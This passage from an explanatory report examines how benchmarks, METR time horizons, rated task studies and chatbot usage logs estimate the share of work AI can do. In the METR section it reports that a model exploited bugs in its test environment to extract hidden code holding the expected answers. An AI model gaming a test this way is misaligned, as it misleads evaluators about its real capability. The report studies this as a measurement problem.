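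Extending the GDPval score to a whole job requires further assumptions. If an occupation barely qualified as digital, with 60% digital tasks by weight, and AI matched professionals on 85% of those tasks and none of the others, it would match them on 51% of the job. This calculation assumes that the test tasks represent all the digital ones, including those that depend on a conversation or on software that only the employer has. GDPval also covers only 44 occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds at least one reasonably well-tested task in only 208 of 923 occupations, across 29 benchmarks.

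A deliberately difficult test is even less useful for estimating the share of work AI can do. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reports that in 2026 Claude Fable 5 took first place on Agent Arena, a leaderboard for agents doing long tasks, but had a pass rate of zero on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam. This is good evidence that some computer work was still beyond one of the best models of mid-2026, but it can't show how common such work is, because a tier selected for difficulty would contain only hard tasks even if they were very rare in practice.

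### Finding the task and answering for it

In all three tests, someone has already decided what needs doing. An employee often has to work this out, perhaps by noticing that a customer has stopped ordering or that the report the boss asked for won't answer the boss's question. Choosing the right task may be harder than doing it, and GDPval can't measure that skill.

The tests also make context easier to gather than it is in real work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply the background material an agent needs, though it may have to look up public information on the web. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context in GDPval, the models did worse. APEX-Agents is more realistic because its folders contain duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients, and the agent has to find what matters. But all the necessary information is still in files, while an office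 worker may need to remember what a colleague mentioned last month.

Epoch AI tested models on tasks based on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A researcher there had earlier tried to automate his own job, but AI failed every task.

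The newer result suggests that gathering context is no longer a complete barrier. However, the models met 65% of the grading criteria, which doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks. A report that meets 13 of 20 criteria scores 65%, but it may be unusable if one of the seven it misses is that the figures are correct. The test also covers only one organisation, whose staff know a lot about getting good work out of AI.

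The three tests involve almost no dealing with people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct client contact, and GDPval excludes work that requires communication between individuals. In all three, the agent receives one set of instructions and hands in one result. It can't ask the client a question, which puts it at a disadvantage compared with a real freelancer, but it also never has to calm an angry client or persuade a colleague to hand over data. Adding interaction might not lower every score, because an agent that could ask which of two designs the client preferred might pass more often.

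A win-or-tie rate counts a serious mistake in a contract the same as a slightly clumsy layout, but the lawyer who sends out an AI-drafted contract is responsible for its mistakes. A lawyer deciding whether to use the AI would want to know how bad its failures are and how easily someone could spot them.

### Does progress on the tests still mean AI is more useful?

The designers accept many of these limits but argue that rising scores are still informative. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, told TechCrunch that as models improve, people in the tested jobs can hand over some of their work and spend time on more valuable things. The Center for AI Safety goes further and argues that the trend in the Remote Labor Index "directly captures" how quickly AI is automating remote work.

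Brand and Burnham take a middle position. They expect models that score higher to be more useful, mainly as assistants for separate tasks. They compare this to what coding agents have done for programmers, who now spend less time writing code and more time planning, delegating and checking.

Chatterji's argument is the easier one to accept. One way to use AI, which Patwardhan and colleagues analyse, is to let it try a task, check the result, and do the work by hand if the result isn't good enough. Ignoring the AI's own running time, the expected time is:

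checking time + (1 − p) × time to do it by hand

Suppose *p*, the chance that the AI's work is good enough, equals the win-or-tie rate. Suppose also that a person can check a seven-hour GDPval task in one hour, catches every failure, and redoes failed work in the full seven hours. The task would then take 4.7 hours on average at the September 2025 rate of 47.6%, and 2.1 hours at a rate of 84.9%. The person would save a lot of time while still checking all of the AI's work and redoing some of it.

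Time savings don't rise in proportion to the automation rate, which is a problem for the Center for AI Safety's stronger claim. Suppose a freelance project takes the median 11.5 hours, checking the AI's attempt takes one hour, and failed attempts are worthless. At an automation rate of 2.5%, a freelancer who tried AI on every project would need 12.2 hours on average, more than without AI. The freelancer would break even at about 8.7%, and at 15.8% would need 10.7 hours. Raising the automation rate more than sixfold, from 2.5% to 15.8%, would therefore take the freelancer from losing about 40 minutes per project to saving about 50.

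Benchmark scores can also rise faster than AI's usefulness. Hong and colleagues warn that developers sometimes train AI to do well on particular benchmarks. GDPval is more vulnerable to this than the Remote Labor Index because 220 of its test tasks are public, compared with only ten of the index's projects.

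## How does AI's success rate change with the length of the task?

A pass rate is an average over tasks of very different lengths. If AI does well on ten-minute tasks and badly on ten-hour ones, the share of work it can do depends on how much of people's work consists of long tasks, and the share it can do will grow as it learns to handle longer ones. Two research groups have found that AI fails more often on longer tasks, but success falls steeply with length in one group's data and barely falls in the other's.

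### The success-duration curve

To measure this, researchers need many tasks, a record of whether AI succeeded at each, and the time each takes a person. They then fit a logistic regression, which draws a straight line through the log-odds of success:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log₁₀(T)

Here *p* is the probability of success and *T* is how long the task takes a human. The slope *b*, usually negative, is the change in log-odds when a task is ten times longer. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of success, and log-odds of 1 mean 73%. The formula uses the logarithm of time because an extra hour makes a big difference to a ten-minute task and very little to a week-long one.

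The curve crosses 50% at T = 10^(−a/b). Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, called this length the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives log-odds of 1.39. A horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

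### METR's horizons

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the current version of the test, which has 228 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions and a scoring program. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It defines the length of each of these tasks as the geometric mean of the successful times.

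Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026. These are four of the most recent, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
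| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 129 days, or a little over four months.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time does depend on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its original 170 tasks with the current 228, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates also used slightly different sets of models.

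The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks, which now matter most. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. Five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. For these reasons, Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

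Cheating makes success on long tasks even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment, for example to extract hidden source code that contained the expected answer. R&D World reports a horizon of about 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR excludes them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

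Equal jumps in the horizon also don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming a straight line and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

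### What a 12-hour horizon leaves out

The people METR timed had little background on each task, so METR compares their times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. A person who already knows a project could do METR's 12-hour tasks in less than 12 hours. An AI with a 12-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in 12 hours.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when a program tested it. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

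In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with data on how well AI does research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons, which METR had not measured, from the models' scores on a broader index. Still, METR's own warnings give reason to expect a large gap.

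*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker where the work required judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. So even within AI research, a time horizon measured on tasks that a program can score is weak evidence of how well models perform on other tasks.

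### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech set out to plot the same curve for work of all kinds. As described earlier, they screened O\*NET tasks with GPT-4 and had experienced workers rate the output on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 means usable without edits. The July 2026 version of their study covers 6,648 tasks.

O\*NET task statements are too vague for anyone to carry out, so GPT-5 turned each into specific assignments of up to about 150 words. The study includes only the 12,078 assignments, one or two per task, that raters confirmed were realistic and representative of the task. For each assignment, a rater scored responses from five of the 41 models without being told that they came from AI, which produced 60,845 evaluations. Raters also estimated how long each assignment would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and a tenth of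 the assignments were estimated to take more than 25 hours.

Overall, the models' output was usable without edits 60% of the time, and length made surprisingly little difference. The slope was −0.27, so an assignment ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to 53.4%. The published curves, with *T* in minutes, give these success rates:

| Human working time | Usable without edits | At least average quality | Better than average |
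|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 57% | 32% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 47% | 25% |
| 80 hours | 51% | 40% | 22% |

The slope varied across the 22 job families. It was steepest in personal care and service (−0.39) and in architecture and engineering (−0.34). In about half the families, including law and healthcare, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Models with more than 100 billion parameters outperformed smaller ones mostly on short tasks, so their success rate fell more steeply as tasks got longer (a slope of −0.32, against −0.23 for smaller models). Newer frontier models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every length.

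### A flat curve makes the horizon almost meaningless

The 50% horizons of the curves in the table depend heavily on the quality standard. The horizon is about 100 hours if the work must be usable without edits, and 2.6 hours if it must be of average quality. If it must be better than average, the curve would cross 50% at about a fifth of a second, far below any task length in the data. The success rates behind these horizons differ much less. Anyone comparing the 100 hours with METR's 17 would wrongly conclude that AI is better at office work than at software.

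This happens because a small move up or down in a nearly level line greatly shifts the point where it crosses 50%. The same problem affects doubling times. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of tasks frontier models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with METR's four months. But they caution that an almost flat curve can have a very short doubling time even when AI barely improves. They prefer to measure progress by the rise in success rates, which was 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year.

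### One improvement on two curves

When Mertens and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's data, the slope was −1.08, four times as steep as their own. For single recent models it is steeper still. The gap between a model's two horizons gives its slope:

b = −1.39 / log₁₀(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

The slope for Mythos Preview is −1.39 / log₁₀(17.4 / 3.1), or about −1.9. For Opus 4.6 it is about −1.4. Pooling strong and weak models probably flattens the curve, which would explain why the pooled slope of −1.08 is shallower.

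A made-up occupation illustrates the effect of the slope. Tasks of 24 minutes, 4 hours and 40 hours each make up a third of its work, and AI currently has a 50% chance of success on the 4-hour tasks. A new model does as well on any task as the old one did on tasks a tenth as long, which moves the curve to the right by a factor of ten.

| | Steep curve (−1.08): before | After | Flat curve (−0.27): before | After |
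|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-minute tasks | 75% | 90% | 57% | 63% |
| 4-hour tasks | 50% | 75% | 50% | 57% |
| 40-hour tasks | 25% | 50% | 43% | 50% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **71%** | **50%** | **57%** |

The average success rate rises by 21 percentage points on the steep curve and by 7 on the flat one. With a slope of −1.9, the success rate on the 4-hour tasks alone would rise from 50% to 87%.

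Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern "crashing waves" and the flat one "rising tides". On a steep curve, AI goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at tasks of a certain length within a short period, while much longer tasks remain out of reach. People whose tasks are all close to that length would have little warning. On a flat curve, AI gets somewhat better at tasks of every length, so workers would have more time to adapt but couldn't protect themselves by moving to longer tasks.

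Even if the curve were very steep, the share for the whole economy could rise smoothly, because tasks of different lengths would reach the steep part at different times. In the example, a nearly vertical curve would raise the average from 50% to 83% and leave the 40-hour tasks at 50%.

The example assumes that both curves move by the same factor, but they have moved at different speeds. If the flat curve's range doubles every 2.7 months, AI's success rate on a task rises from 50% to about 59% after a year. If the steep curve's range doubles every 129 days, it rises from 50% to about 72%, or to over 80% with a slope of −1.9. So METR's results imply a faster rise for tasks near the 50% point, even though their doubling time is longer.

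### Why the two curves differ

Very short tasks explain little of why METR's curve is steeper than the one Mertens and colleagues found. METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, where AI nearly always succeeds, and these could steepen the curve. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99. Their raters may also have misjudged how long assignments take, and random errors of this kind flatten a curve. To explain the whole difference, though, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible.

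They think a more important reason may be that METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, such as finding a subtle bug, while office tasks usually have many acceptable answers. One missed step can ruin a bug fix but only slightly weaken a report. This fits their results for computer and mathematical occupations, where the slope was −0.29, close to the overall figure. If software work inherently had a steep slope, the slope for these occupations should have been steeper than the overall one. The form of the tasks and how they are judged therefore seem to matter more than the field.

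The form of the assignments could also have hidden some of the difficulty of long tasks. Each assignment had to contain all the information needed in about 150 words, and the models were told to answer in at most 700 words. Suppose a consultant spends 20 of a project's 25 hours interviewing staff and collecting figures. If the assignment supplies those findings, the AI only has to do the last five hours of work, but the rater may still count it as a 25-hour task. The factor-of-5.5 check accounts for random errors in people's estimates of duration, but not for this problem.

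A researcher could settle this by giving the same models the same short and long assignments twice, once with the background written out and once with the original files and access to colleagues. If success rates dropped much more on the long assignments than on the short ones in the second version compared with the first, success would fall more steeply with task length in real work than the July results suggest.

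### What the raters could not see

GPT-4 screened the O\*NET tasks and passed 62.6% of them. Raters then chose tasks from a list for their occupation, and the sample is the 6,648 tasks they had rated by July 2026. Raters may have picked tasks they knew well, and it is unclear whether AI does better or worse on those.

Both the assignment and the answer were text. The models never had to open a spreadsheet, work in a company's software or go back and forth with a client. This excludes many causes of failure in the Remote Labor Index, such as broken files and missing media. It also means the study didn't test what the models can do with tools. The newest of the 41 models came out in August 2025, so the study provides no direct evidence about the agents of late 2026.

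The raters judged how a hypothetical manager would view each response. They needed only six months' experience in the occupation, and they did not use the work for anything. A rater could read a maintenance plan and find it acceptable without noticing that step four requires a part the machine doesn't have, which someone following the plan might discover. If such errors are more common and harder to spot in long assignments, the raters would have been too generous to those responses, and the curve would look flatter than it should. The study has no data that could show whether this happened.

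To screen out careless raters, Mertens and colleagues threw out and re-collected about 43% of their initial data, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates. The flat curve is therefore unlikely to be just noise from random clicking, but even careful raters can miss an error that only shows up in use.

### The April figures and the July figures

An earlier version of the study, from April 2026, reported different headline results, and people still quote them. That version was explicitly preliminary and was based on just over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations.

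| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success of frontier models in spring 2024 | About 50% on tasks of 3–4 hours | About 60% on tasks of 1.5 hours |
| Success on such tasks by summer 2025 | About 65% | Above 70% |
| Drop for a task ten times longer | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Doubling time for task length | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Yearly rise in success rate | 8–11 points | 7.9–10 points |
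| Projection | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The first row compares tasks of different lengths, but length explains little of the difference in success rates. On the July curve, success falls from 60% at 1.5 hours to about 58% at 3.5 hours, still well above the 50% Mertens and colleagues reported in April. The additional data raised the estimate of how good models already were in 2024.

Progress did not speed up between the versions, although the doubling time fell by more than a quarter. The yearly rise in success rates was, if anything, slightly smaller in July. The doubling time fell largely because the curve was flatter, so there is good reason to ignore the drop.

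### Why 88% to 97% is not a share of cognitive work

Mertens and colleagues project success rates by assuming that newer models keep raising the log-odds of success at a constant pace. A rise from 60% to 70% in five quarters increases the odds from 1.5 to 2.33, or about 42% a year. If that continued for five more years, the odds would reach about 13.5, a success rate of 93%. For 2030, they project success rates of 88% to 97%, depending on the length of the task, for output that is usable without edits, and 78% to 91% for output better than an average worker's.

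The projection takes a trend from 15 months of model releases and extends it about five years. The researchers call it an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling and algorithmic progress may slow. The warning is reasonable, but the projection is an upper bound only if progress doesn't accelerate, and METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2023 than they did before.

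The projection applies only to the tasks that passed GPT-4's screen, which were 62.6% of all O\*NET tasks. If the projection is exactly right, the rated tasks represent the rest of those that passed, and AI fails all the others, then 88% to 97% would amount to 55% to 61% of all O\*NET tasks (0.626 × 0.88 and 0.626 × 0.97). This is not a share of cognitive work, because many of the tasks that failed the screen are physical, though some are probably cognitive work that GPT-4 classified as unsuited to an LLM. The figure is also too high because it counts every task that passed as a whole task, when many are only partly text and the study tested only the part that an LLM could do in writing.

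A success rate also doesn't measure how much work people could hand over to AI. At 90%, AI might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth, so a firm could learn which nine to delegate. Or it might fail one time in ten on every task, so someone would have to check everything. METR's repeated runs suggest a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near METR's first estimate of GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The MIT study can't distinguish these cases because each model answered each assignment only once.

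## What do records of actual AI use show?

In everyday use, people decide for themselves what to give AI, whereas in a test a researcher chooses the work. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have all published statistics from their chatbot conversation logs, and economists have surveyed workers. Both kinds of record show where people find AI worth trying, but they provide much less information about how well it does the work or how much more it could do.

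### From a conversation to a task

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to match over four million Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. For instance, a request to fix a faulty program might count towards a software developer's task of correcting errors. Software development and writing made up nearly half of all usage, and about 36% of occupations showed use in at least a quarter of their tasks.

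The classifier reads the conversation but usually has no information about the user's job. Data scientists, web developers, database architects and 30 other occupations all have programming tasks of their own, and a chat about code rarely reveals which job the user has. If the classifier has to pick one task, it also picks one occupation, often the wrong one.

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, avoided this choice by matching about 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, all from 2024, to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities instead of its tasks. One of these activities covers all programming, and a conversation could match several.

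They also labelled each conversation twice, once for what the user wanted to do and once for what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, the user is operating office equipment, while the AI is training someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about which work AI affects, depending on whether they count the user's activities or the AI's.

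### Catch-all categories

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares logs from three companies with a survey in which workers reported which parts of their jobs they use AI for. The table shows the most common activity in each source.

| Source | Most common activity | Share of AI use | US workers in jobs that list it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT logs | Editing written materials | 15.1% | 2.4% |
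| Claude logs | Designing computer systems or applications | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Copilot logs | Gathering information | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Workers' own answers | Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 43.0% |

Far more than 2.4% of workers edit text, but O\*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. When a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tighten a paragraph, the classifier may assign the conversation to an editing activity that O\*NET doesn't list for lawyers. Generic activities therefore include conversations from many jobs. The ten most common activities account for 46% to 61% of use in the logs, but only 22% in the survey.

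Across the 332 activities, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.38. Rank correlations were higher, at 0.35 to 0.69. Some of the disagreement may come from timing, since the Copilot data are from 2024 and the ChatGPT data are from a February 2026 release.

Even a perfect classifier wouldn't reveal how many workers use AI for a task, because the number of chats about it also depends on two other things:

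chats about a task = how common the task is × share of workers who use AI for it × chats per use

Suppose half of workers use AI to write reports and half use it to debug software. They write four reports for every bug they fix, but each report takes one chat and each bug takes twelve. The log will then contain three times as many chats about debugging as about reports, even though equal numbers of workers use AI for each. Companies also count usage differently. OpenAI's researchers classify each user message, so an exchange with 20 user messages counts 20 times, while Anthropic's researchers count the whole conversation once.

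According to Bick and colleagues, a July 2026 OpenAI study labels tasks common to many occupations, such as editing, as generic instead of assigning them to one. That seems sensible, but the label doesn't show which jobs those conversations came from.

### Copilot's applicability score

Tomlinson and colleagues turned their activity labels into a score for each occupation. An activity counts as covered if it makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. An LLM then judges whether the AI completed what the user wanted, and how much of the activity the AI showed it could help with or perform. Asking what a mitochondrion is, for example, relates to biological research but covers very little of it. The score is:

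score = Σ (weight × covered × completion × scope)

The weight is the activity's share of the occupation, and "covered" is 1 or 0. Completion is the share of conversations in which the AI finished the task, and scope is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If a covered activity makes up 20% of a job, and the AI finishes the task in 80% of conversations and could handle at least a moderate part of the activity in half, the activity adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 to the score. The researchers calculate one score from users' goals and another from the AI's actions, then average the two.

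Including completion and scope improves on counting chats, but the score is still not a share of work. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% threshold because it left the fewest occupations with coverage of exactly 0 or 1. That helps to rank occupations, but the choice isn't based on how much work AI can do. When they tried thresholds from 0.001% to 1%, the number of workers with a given amount of covered work changed so much that they advise against relying on absolute figures. The threshold is also a share of total use, so if people doubled their use of Copilot for every activity, coverage would not change.

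The ranking of occupations is more stable. It correlates with the 2023 rubric's scores at 0.73 for individual occupations and 0.91 for broad occupational groups.

### What the 2026 logs add

The largest report of this kind is Google's first, *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. Only 14% of conversations were about work, but these covered 68% of occupations, which employ just over 88% of US workers. People used AI for 21% of the tasks in the median occupation with any use, and for more than three quarters of the tasks in only 3% of occupations.

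TechInformed points out that the 21% counts tasks that crossed a usage threshold set by Google. As with Copilot, a different threshold would give a different percentage. The data also exclude Google's agentic coding tools and paid use of its models through the API, which companies use to build AI into their own software. They therefore probably miss a good deal of professional use.

Estimates of automation depend on how each study defines it. Google found that people tried to automate a task from start to finish in less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work. Handa and colleagues classified 43% of Claude conversations as automation, but they counted any request that a user hands over with little involvement, such as translating a document. The two figures therefore don't show that Google's users automate less.

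How much people delegate to AI also depends on the product they use. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic compared ordinary conversations with sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Claude Code users left more decisions to the AI even when the underlying model was the same, so people can move from assistance to automation without any improvement in the model. Usage data that excludes agent sessions will miss much of that change.

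Classification remains a problem in the newer data. In Anthropic's figures for May 2026, document management specialists account for 5.1% of Claude usage, more than any other occupation. Google's researchers also list them among the few occupations with AI use in over three quarters of their tasks. The classifiers are probably matching ordinary office documents to the people whose official job is managing documents, since these specialists are unlikely to be Claude's heaviest users. O\*NET groups the occupation with computing jobs, so some of the usage attributed to computing may be general office work.

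### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined Claude's logs with the 2023 rubric to get a measure they call observed exposure. Their description amounts to this formula:

observed exposure = Σ (time × feasible × used × automation weight)

- **Time** is the share of the occupation's working hours that the task takes.
- **Feasible** is 0 if the 2023 rubric put the task in E0, and 1 if it put the task in any other class.
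- **Used** is 1 if there was enough work-related Claude use for the task in data from August and November 2025. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Automation weight** is 1 for fully automated use and ½ for use as an assistant, so a task with an even mixture gets ¾.

An invented IT job illustrates how the parts fit together:

| Task | Time | Feasible | Used | Automation weight | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
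| Writing code | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Answering colleagues' questions | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Planning projects | 20% | 1 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Repairing hardware | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | | **40%** |

People use Claude for tasks that take up 80% of the working time in this job, but the job's observed exposure is 40%. The score therefore measures neither the share of tasks for which people use AI nor the share of work that AI has taken over.

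Anthropic's observed exposure score for computer and mathematical occupations is 33%. The same occupations score 94% on the rubric when tool-dependent tasks get half credit. Massenkoff and McCrory interpret the gap as showing that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability, but part of the gap comes from the observed exposure formula, which gives assistive use half the weight of automated use. If people used Claude for every feasible task in these occupations but only as an assistant, observed exposure would be no more than 50%. At a score of 33%, the tasks in which people use Claude could take up anywhere from 33% of working time, if all the use is automated, to 66%, if none of it is.

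Computer programmers score highest, at 75%. Even if Claude had been used for every one of their tasks, about half of that use would have to be automated to give that score. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, such as cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data.

The logs cover only Claude, so doing the same work with ChatGPT or Gemini doesn't raise the score. The researchers also had to decide how much use was enough to count, and how much more weight to give automation than assistance. The ranking of occupations barely changed when they tried many different answers. This supports the ranking, but it isn't evidence that 33% is the right level.

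### The feasibility gate is partly circular

Massenkoff and McCrory's chart shows observed exposure as a red area inside a larger blue area of feasible work, and they expect the red area to grow until it covers the blue. But the formula for observed exposure excludes any AI use in tasks rated E0 in the rubric.

The measure therefore cannot correct the rubric's mistakes from 2023. Google's researchers found car technicians and industrial mechanics using AI to interpret test results and debug electrical wiring, often with the help of images. If the rubric had put such a task in E0, that use would not count. Use on tasks that became feasible only because models improved would not count either. The measure can show that people still rarely use AI for a task the rubric rates as feasible, but not that the rubric's ratings were too pessimistic.

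The gate also guarantees some agreement between observed exposure and the rubric, so a fairer comparison uses the logs from before the gate is applied. Only about 3% of Claude usage was in E0 tasks, and Anthropic found that 68% was in E1 tasks, which make up only about 15% of all tasks. This is good evidence that the rubric identifies the kind of work people bring to a chatbot. But programming and writing dominate Claude usage, so the agreement depends mostly on a fairly small number of tasks and is weak evidence about whether the rubric rates the thousands of others correctly.

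### Tests against employment

Massenkoff and McCrory wanted a measure to help detect job losses early. They compared workers in the top quarter of observed exposure with those with none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the exposed group has risen slightly relative to the other group, but by an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point.

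They did find that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022. This result is barely statistically significant, and some of those workers may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to education. Exposed workers also differ from the comparison group in much more than AI use. Before ChatGPT, they earned 47% more and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. A weak market for office jobs could therefore produce the same pattern.

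Observed exposure also correlates with official US employment projections for 2024 to 2034, with projected growth 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure. The rubric alone shows no such correlation. This is a weak test because it compares exposure with a forecast instead of actual employment. Massenkoff and McCrory note that past official projections have predicted little more than extending existing trends would have.

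### Who is having the conversations?

Yin and Ogut (2026) argue in *Who Uses AI?* that these measures partly reflect who uses a company's chatbot. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of enterprise ones, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but account for 0.7% of conversations.

Anthropic's June 2026 report allows a partial check on the consumer figure, because it links survey answers from about 9,700 regular Claude users to their sessions. About 30% of them have computing jobs, close to the share in the logs. But managers are 23% of respondents, while management tasks account for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for things other than managing. A manager who uses it to write a program would appear in the logs as a programmer. An occupation's share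 of the logs can therefore be far from its share of users, even though the two are close for computing.

Yin and Ogut tested how much the user base matters by taking a measure built like Massenkoff and McCrory's and changing only the source of the conversation shares. They then used 13.1 million US survey records from 2015 to 2024 to estimate how employment in more exposed occupations changed after 2022. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points using the latest.

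When Yin and Ogut used enterprise data from the same releases, the estimates changed from negative to positive, but none of the positive estimates was statistically significant. They also report that all ten of their main employment estimates are negative, including the two that use enterprise data. The change of sign therefore seems to depend on how the conversation shares enter the exposure score.

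They attribute the difference to which workers use Claude through each channel, since both channels use the same family of models and the same classifier. But the enterprise data come from the API, where a company's software may send requests without a worker typing a prompt. The channels can therefore also differ in which tasks they handle and how automated those tasks are.

None of these estimates is good evidence of how AI affected jobs, because employment trends already differed before 2022 for six of the ten measures. The comparison is more useful as a warning against treating an exposure score built from one company's logs as a fixed property of an occupation.

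### What reweighting can and can't fix

Yin and Ogut's remedy is to divide an occupation's score by how over-represented it is in the logs:

over-representation = share of conversations / share of employment

This ratio is 32 / 3.4, or about 9.4, for computing jobs in the consumer data and 0.7 / 8.8, or about 0.08, for food preparation. After this correction, the fall in employment associated with one standard deviation of exposure shrank from 0.139 to 0.010 percentage points for the Claude-based measure, and from 0.191 to 0.110 for a Copilot-based one. The link between Massenkoff and McCrory's measure and official employment projections shrank by 45%.

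The correction doesn't address selection within an occupation. Accountants who use Claude may do different tasks from those who don't, and no data are available on how accountants in general divide their time among O\*NET tasks. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and corrected estimates as the two ends of a range. They have to assume that selection within occupations works in the same direction as selection between them, because otherwise the true effect would lie outside the range.

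There is a more basic problem. Over-representation is the number of conversations per worker, compared with the average for all occupations. It is high for computing jobs partly because Claude attracts programmers and partly because programmers really do use AI much more than cooks. Dividing by it removes both. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that if a score consists only of conversation shares, the correction turns it into the occupation's share of employment:

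share of conversations / (share of conversations / share of employment) = share of employment

No information about AI use is left. The Claude-based measure also contains the rubric's ratings, so some of its content remains, but its new ranking shows the same tendency. The correction replaced statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries at the top with customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, which are all very large occupations. A 93% drop in an estimate after such a correction therefore doesn't show that 93% of the estimate was bias.

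### Asking workers instead

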